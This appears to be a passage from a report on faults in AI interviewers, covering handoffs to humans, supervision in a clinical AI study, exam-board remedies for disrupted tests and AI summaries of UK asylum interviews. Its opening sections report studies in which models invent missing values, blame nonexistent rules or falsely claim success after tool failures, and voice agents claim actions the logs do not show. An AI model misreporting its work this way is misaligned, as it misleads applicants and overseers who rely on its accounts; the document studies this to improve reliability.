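Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave a model questions it could answer only by looking something up, and made every lookup fail. When the lookup returned an explicit error, the model always reported the failure honestly under their standard instructions. When the lookup returned "ok" with the value blacked out, the model dishonestly presented a value it didn't have or blamed a rule that didn't exist in 45.3% of replies. Most of these results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, but *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that use tools over several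 turns. The agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

Enabling an AI interviewer to report its faults is mostly an engineering task. If speech recognition returns a blank after 40 seconds of speech, the software should send the model "speech detected, no transcript" instead of an empty answer, so that the model can report the failure. This can't help when the transcript is missing a "not", because the model receives no sign of an error.

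A fixed reply format helps too. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 requests, each with a record of why it had failed, such as a missing attachment, and counted how often the replies claimed success anyway. One version of the instructions asked only for an accurate and helpful answer. Another also told the model to disclose limits and not to claim unsupported success. A third required the reply to state the status, evidence, limitation and next action.

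| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to be transparent | Four-part report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |

The share of useful replies also rose, from 74.9% with ordinary instructions to 98.8% with the four-part report, so the models weren't just refusing to help. But every task contained a failure, so the test can't show whether the format makes models report faults that aren't there.

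The high rates under ordinary instructions came largely from requests that pressured the model. Among the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first, false claims of success reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, but were close to zero for neutral requests. A calm interview may be closer to the neutral case, but an operator applies much the same pressure when it tells its interviewer to cover every topic and always pick one of the listed answers.

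Voice agents also claim to have done things they haven't. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested 11 of them on 3,300 simulated calls, and 10 at least once reported completing an action when evidence from the system was missing or contradicted the claim. Reviewers found only 27 clear cases among 1,290 failed checks, but they counted conservatively. An AI interviewer should say "I have corrected that" only after the log shows the change, and ordinary software can enforce this without relying on the model to report accurately.

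### What developers' rules say

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, which affect what an interviewer built on such a model will say by default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models not to mislead people, either by making false statements or by withholding something that would materially change their understanding. A model should be forthright about its capabilities and actions, and should try to acknowledge a significant error immediately, before correcting course. Under these rules, giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. The model should also weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, which is close to the stopping rule.

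One of the examples fits an interview almost exactly. A user holds a printed page up to the camera, and glare makes it unreadable. In the approved reply, the system mentions the problem and asks the user to move the page or read it aloud.

The company deploying the model can override the rule against lying with an explicit instruction, which is a weakness. In another example, a business tells its assistant, "Fred", to hide that it runs on GPT-4. In the approved reply, Fred is evasive about the model but still says it is a bot. Under these rules, an operator could apparently instruct an AI interviewer to keep quiet about faults, although OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead people may break its usage policies. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce an August update with a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".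 Operators should still require disclosure in their own instructions, since GPT-5.6 Terra's 25% shows that published rules don't guarantee it.

Apart from any legal duty, telling people at the start that they are talking to an AI is useful because the same sentence can explain how to ask for a repeat, a switch to text or a person. Some operators may fear that this disclosure drives people away, but we can't tell from the April telephone survey whether it does. Of the 70 people who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction, which disclosed the AI. There was no human interviewer for comparison, and people hang up on human survey callers too.

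### A lost answer, handled badly and well

Suppose the candidate for the customer service job has just spent 40 seconds describing a difficult customer, and speech recognition has returned nothing.

In the bad version, the interviewer says, "Great, thank you for sharing that. What salary are you looking for?" The candidate names a figure and leaves the call satisfied. The summary says that the candidate gave no example of dealing with a difficult customer.

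When a job candidate's answer is lost, a good AI interviewer says, "I'm sorry, our system did not record your last answer. Could you tell me again about the difficult customer? A short version is fine, or you can type it." The candidate explains that a refund was late and that she phoned the bank. The interviewer asks, "You phoned the bank about a late refund. Have I got that right?" She says yes, and the system notes in the record that her first answer was lost to a system fault.

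If the system loses the second answer too, the interviewer doesn't ask for a third. It says, "Our system has now lost two of your answers, so I am going to stop here. A recruiter will call you today to finish the interview." It can promise this call only if a recruiter will make it.

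## Handing the interview to a human

A handoff transfers an interview in progress to a human interviewer or reschedules it with one. The system has to decide to hand over, tell the applicant, save what they said, and find and brief a person, who then resumes the interview or starts again. If the system promises a job candidate a call from a recruiter, the promise helps only if the recruiter calls and knows what went wrong.

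### From the trigger to the new conversation

Long before AI interviewers were common, researchers studied when customer service chatbots should hand over to a human. *Time to Transfer* (2020) treated this as a prediction task, in which a model follows the conversation and transfers the customer when it predicts that the chatbot will fail or detects that the customer is upset. The paper doesn't count a slightly early handoff as a complete mistake, which also makes sense for interviews. *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff and Service Satisfaction* (2021) trained one model to predict both the need for a handoff and the customer's satisfaction. Satisfaction is a weaker guide in interviews, because a candidate may hang up satisfied without knowing that the system dropped the word "not" from an answer.

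An interview therefore needs triggers for handover besides the estimated probability of a fault. Zhao and Wei propose handing over when mandatory evidence is missing, when sources conflict, and before any action that can't be undone. Under such a rule, an AI interviewer with no usable answer about an applicant's right to work would call in a person even if the conversation had sounded fine.

Frequent handoffs may mean that the software is working well or that something needs fixing. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design paper on AI agents that predict their own failures, argues that a timely handoff is a sign of a robust system. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for people and AI agents who share work, treats a high rate of abstentions as a possible sign of missing tools or unclear policies. The operator should log the reason for each handoff,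 because handoffs caused by an unreliable supplier need a different remedy from those made because interviewees asked for a person.

The message should tell the applicant that a handoff is happening, why, and when the person will be available. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, includes a test of whether a reply really connects a customer to a human. A live transfer or a statement that a human will get in touch passes, but a phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page fails. By that standard, "Please contact our recruitment team" is not a handoff. The test checks only the wording, so "A recruiter will call you" passes even if nobody calls, and the operator has to count the calls as well.

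Before the call ends, the system should save the audio, the transcript, the facts the applicant has confirmed, the topics still to cover and the time the fault began. It should save the audio even when the transcript is useless, since a person may be able to understand it. It should also give the file a status such as "interrupted by a system fault", because "incomplete" would make it look as if the applicant lost interest.

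The person who takes over must be able to act on the problem. Zhao and Wei want a reviewer who is competent to make the decision and has the authority to ask for information, overrule the software or stop the process. A call-centre worker who can only take a message doesn't meet that standard. CHAP's rules for handing over work at the end of a shift transfer tasks only once the receiving person accepts them. The same rule would stop an interrupted interview from sitting in a shared inbox while each recruiter assumes another is handling it.

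Commercial tools already pass on plenty of material. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that none of this establishes whether the person receiving it has understood it. A recruiter with a minute to spare won't read a 20-minute transcript, so a short note is better:

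"The applicant is interviewing for a customer service job. Speech recognition lost two answers about a difficult customer. She confirmed that she left the call centre in March and is willing to work nights. The interview still has to cover the difficult customer and salary."

The recruiter can then open the call by reading the confirmed facts back to the candidate, who can correct mistakes in the record or in the recruiter's understanding of it.

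If the component that failed also produced the interview notes, the recruiter who takes over should ask again about any fact that could decide the outcome. *Agentic Metacognition* holds that a user should never have to repeat anything after a handoff. That is a good rule for a query about a late parcel, but it is too strict for an interview with unreliable notes.

Resuming the interview makes sense when the fault has a clear starting point and the applicant has confirmed the earlier answers. If nobody knows how long the transcript had been wrong, or the software kept interrupting, starting again is safer. Either way, the recruiter should use the same question guide as the software, so that the fault doesn't give the applicant a different interview from everyone else.

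### When the applicant asks for a person

An applicant who asks for a human shouldn't have to prove that the software has failed. The system should detect most faults before the applicant has to ask, but the applicant may have a reason it can't detect, such as a stammer or a subject they don't want to discuss with a machine. It shouldn't require an explanation, since that could force someone to disclose a disability.

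The system can reasonably ask one clarifying question, because an applicant who says "Can I talk to someone about the hours?" may only be asking about the job. After that, it should arrange the handoff. It should log the request as a request for a person, not as a withdrawal, and hide it from whoever makes the decision. Some applicants have a legal right to human review, but the option is worth offering to the others too.

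### Staffing for ordinary days and for outages

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 AI interviews in an eight-hour day, 7% of them fail, and a human interviewer needs 20 minutes to finish each one:

1,000 × 7% × 20 minutes = 1,400 minutes, or about 23 staff hours

Three people working eight hours each could cover this on paper. But they would be busy 97% of the time, and whenever several interviews failed close together, a queue would form that they could hardly ever clear. Call centres use a standard formula, Erlang C, to estimate such queues. It assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length. With 8.75 failures an hour, it gives these results:

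| People on duty | Chance that an applicant has to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 22% | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 9% | 35 seconds |

An operator that wants to transfer applicants immediately therefore needs five or six people, about twice the number calculated from the 23 hours. It needs fewer if it books calls for later in the day.

Requests for a human add to the staff's workload. If another 5% of applicants refuse to talk to an AI, as in the Philippine experiment, the total rises from 23 staff hours to 40. If the operator lets applicants choose at the start and 22% choose a human, as in the same experiment, those interviews alone take 73 staff hours.

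An outage stops many interviews at once, instead of one at a time. At 1,000 interviews a day, a one-hour outage stops about 125. A team of five can complete 15 interviews in that hour, which leaves 110 applicants waiting. Once the software is back, ordinary failures take up 8.75 of the 15 interviews the team can complete each hour, leaving 6.25 for the backlog. Clearing it takes almost 18 hours, or more than two working days.

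No operator will keep 40 spare recruiters for such an hour, nor does it need to. If an AI interview lasts ten minutes, only about 21 people are mid-interview when the outage begins. The other 104 have lost no answers, and the AI can interview them later if they are happy to wait. If the team starts with the 21, it can finish their interviews in under an hour and a half. This works only if the system saved a list of who was mid-interview somewhere the outage doesn't affect.

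### When nobody is free

The applicant should hear how long the wait is and be able to choose between waiting, booking a call, and continuing with the AI interviewer once it works again. If the call can't happen before the employer draws up its shortlist, the employer should keep the applicant's place open.

Sometimes the software needs only a little help. CHAP describes an AI agent that asks a human colleague a quick question in the middle of a task, offering a few possible answers and a default in case nobody replies in time. In its example, a customer with two orders mentions cancelling one. An AI interviewer could use the same method to play a colleague ten seconds of audio and ask whether the candidate said "have" or "have not". If each question takes a minute, one person could answer 60 in an hour but could take over only three interviews in that time.

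When the human is slow to reply, a safer default is to leave the fact marked as unconfirmed and ask the applicant. Assuming the transcript is right would bring back the silent failure that the question to the human was supposed to prevent.

If a patient may be having a heart attack, a clinic's system needs to tell them to get emergency care immediately rather than book a call, whether or not a member of staff is free.

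### A physician watching every chat

An operator doesn't have to search for a free person to take over an interview if one is there from the start. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested this with AMIE, Google's history-taking chatbot, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. A physician watched each chat live through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician's camera and microphone were off, but patients knew that someone was watching.

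Seven physicians shared the work. They had instructions to interrupt the chat in any of four situations:

- They had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction with the AI was causing the patient significant emotional distress.
- They saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient explicitly asked to end the session.

After each chat, the physician spoke to the patient, dealt with any concerns and corrected AMIE's errors. The researchers paused after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working, and made no changes to the protocol.

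| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Did not complete the consent form | 20 |
| Did not turn up | 6 |
| Began the session | 114 |
| Could not finish because of system failures | 5 |
| Protocol deviations or technical problems on the patient's side | 7 |
| Turned out during the chat to meet an exclusion criterion | 2 |
| Finished | 100 |

There were no safety stops, but the physicians made remarks to three patients. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had said the patient's surgery was still to come when it had already happened.

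In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) of Google present the absence of safety stops as evidence that AMIE's conversations were safe. It is some evidence, but 100 chats are too few to rule out a rare harm. It is little evidence that the software worked, because none of the four criteria for a safety stop covers a technical fault. System failures ended five of the 114 sessions (4.4%), and none of these counted as a safety stop. That rate is not far below the 7% in the Philippines, though five cases give only a very rough estimate.

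The patients were also easier than average to interview. They were adults who already attended the clinic, spoke English as their main language and had a single, non-emergency complaint. They needed a laptop or desktop computer because the supervision didn't work on a phone. The researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Only 39% of the patients were known to be 50 or older, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits. Supervisors noted that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines.

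Two patients got through even this screening. One wanted to discuss something related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, although their appointments listed other reasons. Any clinic that screens certain cases out of AI interviews will sometimes discover one during a chat, so it needs to have a handoff ready.

Halfway through the study, a shortage of computing power made AMIE's replies very slow. The researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a minimal loss of quality. The safety record therefore covers two versions of AMIE, with roughly 50 chats each.

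The weakest part was the handoff to the clinician who then saw the patient. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits that took place, and in 16 of these (27%) they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. AMIE was separate from the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, only the trainee received the transcript, not the senior doctor who oversaw the plan. Clinicians who had a chance to read the output found it helpful in 75% of cases. Better integration with the record system could solve much of the delivery problem, but busy clinicians may still not have time to read the output.

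Supervision on this scale is expensive. Each patient needed a physician for the whole chat and the conversation afterwards, and often for help with the setup. The study calls this "resource intensive" but gives no cost. If it took 30 minutes per patient, supervising all 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study would take 726 physician hours. Insight Health, which sells a similar product, estimates that its agent saves around 20 minutes per specialist visit, so the supervision would take more of doctors' time than the software saved.

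Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam describe live supervision as one way to maximise safety, and compare it to the way senior doctors oversee trainees. Reviewing chats afterwards takes less of a physician's time, because they don't have to sit through the typing. The French company Alan has physicians rate each of its health chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. In earlier simulations, AMIE only took the history, and an overseeing physician received its suggestions afterwards. This kind of review can still catch bad advice or a wrong surgery date, but a review 15 minutes later won't help a patient whose chat has frozen.

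### Supervisors' attention

Software that nearly always works is hard to supervise well. AMIE's supervisors said they mostly just observed, because the chats needed little help from them. Each watched about 14 chats on average, spread over months, so the study can't show how alert they would be after hundreds. It also doesn't show how well one person could watch five chats at once, because each chat had its own supervisor.

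Three other physicians later rated each conversation and gave few poor marks, mainly for gaps in the patient's family or medical history. This suggests that the supervisors didn't miss many bad conversations, but it is only a partial check, because the physicians were rating quality and not looking for times when a supervisor should have stopped the conversation.

Better software may make human reviewers less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) points to evidence that recruiters with better AI were "falling asleep at the wheel". But in its own comparison of ways to match CVs to jobs, human oversight produced fairer results between men and women than AI alone. Neither finding is about live interviews, but they suggest that a human check can be valuable and that operators shouldn't assume it will remain so as the software improves.

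An operator could have supervisors conduct their own interviews and join the AI's conversations only when an alarm sounds. Supervisors would then stay in practice and could cover many more applicants, but they would miss every fault that doesn't set off an alarm, such as AMIE's mistake about the surgery date.

### Whether a human with the AI's notes judges independently

A human interviewer who takes over needs the notes, but the notes may also shape their opinion of the applicant. Zhao and Wei warn that a reviewer can anchor on the software's score, or try to confirm its conclusion instead of assessing the evidence. An experiment described in TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* suggests this influence can be very strong.

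People don't always defer to the AI. Recruiters in the Philippines gave its interviews less weight than their own. But *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cites research in which human intervention made automated decisions less accurate, so a reviewer who disagrees with the software may be wrong.

In Boston, clinicians who had been able to read AMIE's output said in 57% of cases that the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. They said they shifted from gathering information to verifying it. That saves time and may well improve the visit, but a clinician verifying a list may not ask about something that isn't on it. Some supervisors worried about this kind of anchoring. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the changes were for the better.

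A score alone is especially hard to check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the example of software that transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. The risk it lists is that the software will underrate applicants. A reviewer who sees only "41" can't tell whether the candidate answered badly or the software transcribed the answer incorrectly, so they also need the recording.

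When an interview is interrupted, the operator can separate the facts from the AI's opinions. The recruiter needs to know at the start that the candidate left the call centre in March and that two answers are missing. They should see the AI's score and its view of how well she communicates only after writing down their own judgement, if at all.

Operators can test whether human review works. Zhao and Wei suggest comparing people who work alone, people who see the AI's prediction, people who also see the evidence for it, and a system that refers only the cases it is unsure about to a person. They would measure how long reviewers take, how many errors they correct, how serious the remaining errors are, and whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups of applicants. They argue that having a human in the process is weak evidence of safety unless that person has the time, information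 and authority to correct the system.

### How applicants react to human review

Applicants generally like to have a human involved. Zhao and Wei summarise two 2026 studies by Zhou, Li and Cao, in which rejected applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager had reviewed the AI's rejection. The studies measured reactions, so they don't show that the reviewed decisions were more accurate or fair.

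*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* compared human review with other safeguards. American job seekers in the study each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that they would choose a system.

| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
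| A human makes the decision, with help from AI | 27.2 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

People valued a second look about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants or 30%. If they wanted it mainly because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. People may value being able to appeal for its own sake, as a sign of respect, or they may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many errors. In either case, an operator can't take applicants' approval of its review process as evidence that the process catches errors.

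Applicants also made little distinction between having a human decide on everyone with suggestions from the AI and having the AI screen people out before a human decided among the rest. The first arrangement was just three points more popular, although it is the only one in which a human sees the people whom the AI would reject. An applicant whose answers the software lost could badly need that human review.

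These were choices between imaginary systems, and human review had no downside for the applicants. In a real process it can cause a delay, and the reviewer may simply agree with the software. Evidence from people who had just received a decision is less favourable to human involvement. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment in which nearly 250 people completed an online application exercise and were then accepted or rejected. They found the decision about equally fair whether it came from an algorithm, a manager or a manager using an algorithm. People may care much less about a human's role when they judge a single result than when they compare two processes.

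Rejection by a person can hurt more than rejection by an algorithm. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026) summarises a study that found no significant difference in applicants' immediate emotions after the two kinds of rejection. But those rejected by a person brooded more and blamed themselves more, and both differences were moderate. Human review is still worth offering to someone whose interview broke down, since it may get them the job. But the finding gives the recruiter a reason to say at the start of the call that the system was at fault, because an applicant who is later turned down may otherwise blame themselves for the broken interview too.

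## Correcting the record and offering a retake

A recruiter can finish a broken interview with one phone call, but the damaged record stays in the operator's files, where a scoring model or another recruiter may use it. The operator has to prevent that and decide what counts as the applicant's result. Exam boards have long faced the same decision when computers crash during tests.

### Securing the record

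The operator should suspend any automatic deletion of the audio, transcript and logs, because without them it may never find out whom the fault affected. In spring 2015, online school tests broke down in Montana, Nevada and North Dakota. Martineau and Dadey (2016) tried to measure the effects in *Final Report on Online Interruptions of the Spring 2015 Smarter Balanced Assessment*, but the states' systems had apparently not captured the data needed to study most types of interruption. The researchers could analyse only one type, in which a server failure logged students out. An AI interviewer that logs every failure as "call ended" would also leave its operator without the data to study most failures.

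American professional standards for educational and psychological testing call on testers to document disruptions and report them to whoever uses the scores. In an interview record, "Topics 10 to 14 not asked, system fault at 14:32" is much more useful to a recruiter than five blank lines. The note has to appear in the summary as well as the transcript.

The operator also needs to block the score, because scoring often starts automatically when a call ends, and a low score may trigger a rejection before anyone has seen the note. The operator should then tell the applicant what is missing, what the options are and how long they have to choose.

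### Correcting an answer

Correcting the record is appropriate when the error is small and the evidence survives. If the transcript lacks the "not" in "I have not worked nights", a recruiter can listen to the audio and put it back. The operator should keep the original version, with the date and the reason for the change, and then redo the summary and score, which would otherwise still reflect the error.

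If the audio is gone, the applicant's account of what they said is effectively a new answer. This hardly matters for the date someone left a job, which the employer can check, but it matters more for a story about a difficult customer, which the applicant has had time to improve. The record should show that the answer came later and why.

### Nine topics out of fourteen

Correction can't restore a question that nobody asked. Suppose a candidate averages 80% on nine topics, and then the system drops the other five of the planned 14. Her overall score depends on how the operator treats those five:

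| Treatment of the five lost topics | Calculation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for each | (9 × 80 + 5 × 0) / 14 | 51% |
| Leave them out | (9 × 80) / 9 | 80% |
| Full marks for each | (9 × 80 + 5 × 100) / 14 | 87% |

Counting the lost topics as zero penalizes the candidate for the operator's fault. An operator could easily do this by accident if its software adds up 14 score boxes and five are empty.

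Leaving the topics out is much fairer, but the 80% is then based on nine topics instead of 14. If scores vary randomly from topic to topic, that makes the margin of error about 25% larger, since √(14/9) ≈ 1.25. The Philippine firm's interview guide also had a fixed order, so a call that dropped early would always lose the later topics. If those topics were harder, 80% would be too high. And if one of them was the right to work, averaging the other answers can't make up for the missing answer.

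The lowest and highest possible scores can show whether the candidate needs a retake at all. With a pass mark of 50%, she passes even with five zeros, so the employer can simply move her on. With a pass mark of 70%, she needs an average of 52% on the lost topics:

(70 × 14 − 80 × 9) / 5 = 52

She would probably manage that, but the employer doesn't know, and should either assume she would or ask her the five questions. With a pass mark of 90%, even full marks on those five wouldn't be enough. Rejecting her without a retake would still be risky, because the fault that ended the call may have damaged her earlier answers too. An employer with one vacancy has no fixed pass mark and has to rank her against people who answered all 14 topics, so a retake is the better choice.

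### How exam boards fill the gaps

Exam interruptions are common. *Determining the Overall Impact of Interruptions During Online Testing* (Sinharay, Wan and colleagues, 2014) described them as seemingly unavoidable. HumRRO's *TNReady Disruption Impact Study* found that when Tennessee tested students online in 2018, between 4% and 30% experienced a disruption, depending on the exam. The Center for Assessment, an American testing consultancy, advises checking the effect on participation and scores, then on individual questions. An interview operator needs to check participation as well as scores, because an applicant who gave up after a crash has no score to compare.

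In *An Investigation Into the Impact of Test Session Disruptions for At-Home Test Administrations*, Castellano, Sinharay and colleagues (2023) compared people whose admissions test was disrupted with similar people whose test was not. Disruptions lowered scores slightly on average, and little difference remained once the researchers removed some of the disrupted records. This would fit with most people recovering and a few losing a lot, so a small average effect is a poor reason to refuse someone a remedy.

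California's bar exam, which people must pass to practise law in the state, offers two different ways to estimate a missing score. In July 2021 some test takers' screens went black or blue. State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* (2025) explains that those who couldn't resume where they had left off could retake that session, and only that session, from the start. For written answers, the State Bar calculated what each affected person would probably have scored:

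Expected score = the person's average on unaffected questions + (others' average on this question − others' overall average)

The "others" are test takers who had no technical trouble on the written questions. If they averaged 78 overall and 76 on one question, that question was two points harder than usual. Someone who averaged 70 on the other questions would be expected to score 68 on that one. If the person's actual score was 60, the State Bar raised it to 68, but if it was 72, the score stayed the same.

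An AI interviewer that asks thousands of applicants the same questions could do this too. If other applicants score five points lower on the candidate's five lost topics than they do overall, her expected score on those topics is 75%, and her total becomes 78%. This corrects for the difficulty of the lost topics but still assumes that she is as good at handling customer complaints as at everything else.

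### The February 2025 bar exam

The faults in February 2025 were far worse. About two thirds of the 4,231 test takers sat the exam remotely and the rest at test centres. Both groups reported frozen screens, lost connections and delayed typing. In a State Bar survey with a 66% response rate, 86% of respondents said the technology had interfered moderately or significantly with their performance.

For missing answers, the State Bar used a statistical method called the Rasch model, which estimates the chance of a right answer from the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

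P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The model estimates a person's ability from the questions they answered, so it needs enough of them. California required at least 114 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions, or two thirds, and at least four of the six written parts. The candidate who covered nine of 14 topics (64%) falls just short of that two-thirds standard. An interview has far fewer questions than a bar exam, which is a reason to be stricter.

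The model did little for most test takers. It could fill in missing multiple-choice answers for 382 people, but 205 of them were missing only one. Nobody knew why those answers were blank, and some people may just have skipped the question. Most of the damage left no blanks, because someone whose typing lagged for an hour could still submit a complete but worse essay. The same can happen in an interview, where an applicant whom the software keeps interrupting may still have an answer on record for all 14 topics.

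The State Bar's testing consultant looked for a valid way to sort people by how badly the faults had affected them, using complaints, survey answers, word counts and technical support records. The committee in charge concluded that it couldn't recommend individual adjustments for specific disruptions. Instead, it proposed lowering the pass mark to 534 points for everyone, which the California Supreme Court adopted. A lower pass mark is quick and nobody has to prove anything. But it helps people whose exams ran smoothly as much as those whose screens froze ten times, and better logs might have allowed a fairer remedy.

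More remedies followed over several months:

- Test takers who couldn't start the exam, or who had completed too little of it, got the offer of a retake in March.
- The California Supreme Court later approved estimated scores for the performance test, a practical exercise that the faults had badly disrupted.
- People who had nearly passed, and whose written answers had therefore had a second reading, received the higher of the two marks instead of the average. Bloomberg Law's *Over 200 More California Bar Takers to Pass After New Adjustment* (2025) reported that this would turn more than 200 fails into passes.
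- The State Bar waived exam fees through 2026 for those who had withdrawn or failed, and the court expanded a provisional licence programme, according to State Bar of California's *Supreme Court Approves Expanding Provisional Licensure Program*.

*California's February 2025 Bar Exam Sees Record-High 56% Pass Rate* reports that about 56% of test takers passed, a record for the winter exam. Bonus points for people who had taken part in an earlier trial also helped raise the rate. The repairs had problems too. *State Bar asks high court to approve remedies* (Daily Journal, 2025) mentions scoring errors, and nine more people passed in May.

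California had to invent much of this afterwards, while thousands of people waited. Employers have less time, because the job may be filled within weeks. They should write their rules for missing answers before the first interview, when nobody yet knows which applicants the rules will favour.

### Questions the applicant has already heard

A retake provides new evidence for judging the applicant, but it may also give them an advantage. If the call dropped before the last five topics, the applicant hasn't heard those questions and gains little beyond extra time. If they answered those questions but the system lost the answers, they have already had practice.

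The effect of hearing a question before a retake depends on the question. A patient who was asked which medicines they take may fetch the boxes before the second call, which improves the history. A job candidate who was asked about a difficult customer may come back with a more polished story. The employer can ask about a difficult colleague instead, but that question may be easier or harder. A simpler solution is to send all applicants the topics in advance, so that nobody gains much from hearing them early.

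Repeating only the affected part also limits the advantage a retake gives. If the candidate redoes all 14 topics and the employer counts her better total, she gets two chances at the nine topics that worked the first time. If her score varies between interviews with a standard deviation of five points, taking the better of two adds about 2.8 points on average (5 × 0.56), even if she hasn't improved. California's choice of the higher mark gave near-passers a similar advantage.

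An extra 2.8 points is still much less than the 29 points she would lose if the employer counted five topics as zero. When the operator is at fault, it seems right to give the applicant a small advantage rather than a large disadvantage. But when applicants are competing for one job, that advantage harms another applicant, so the employer should keep the nine sound answers and repeat the rest.

If speech recognition failed because of an applicant's accent, it will probably fail again, so the retake should be with a human interviewer or in text.

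### The summaries of British asylum interviews

A record can be wrong even when a human conducted the interview. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Officials then decide whether the applicant can stay.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which officials were given AI summaries of interview transcripts. They spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Specialists had first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. Of the 26 officials who answered a survey, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in them.

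The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. But the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the result doesn't show what officials do when they receive a flawed one.

The tool went into live use in April 2026. By July, specialists had checked only 203 summaries, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026). Of these, 22% failed. A second review covered 56 of the 203 and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Both rates are well above 9%. If the sample is typical and every case had a summary, roughly 10,000 to 15,500 summaries were unfit for use.

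The live and pilot figures may not measure the same thing. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) quotes the department's rule that a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Leaving out important facts lowers a separate relevance score, but a low relevance score alone doesn't fail a summary. The pilot counted missing information, so the true gap between the live and pilot figures could be larger.

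In *Asylum: Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible, Alex Norris, said that the department gives asylum claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth points out, but they can't see the summary.

The government's main reply is that people make the decisions. Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they have considered it. In October 2026 a spokesperson added that the department monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

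Critics doubt that officials can read the whole transcript, as required, and still save time by using a summary. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) argues that checking a summary against the whole transcript would leave hardly any time saving, and suggests that officials rely on the summaries instead. The time saving doesn't prove this, since a good overview can make a long document quicker to read, and officials in the pilot said that the summary worked as a refresher. But the summaries had no references to the transcript, so checking one fact could mean searching 50 pages. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) adds that officials don't have to verify the summary against its source. An official could therefore read everything, as required, and still miss a discrepancy between the two.

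The barristers propose an audit trail that records each step of a decision, which would show whether officials open the transcript. They also suggest letting the claimant or their adviser see the summary before the decision. This is probably the best single fix, because the claimant is most likely to notice if something important is missing. It would take time, and some claimants would need a translation. The legal opinion also suggests a less demanding alternative, an index that points officials to the relevant paragraphs without rewriting them.

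Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls on the Home Office to suspend the tools, commission an independent audit and introduce measures for the people already affected. If 15% or more of the summaries were unfit, the Home Office should review past cases whether or not it suspends the tools. The transcripts still exist, so it could start with refused claims and check each summary against the interview.

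### Tracing past cases

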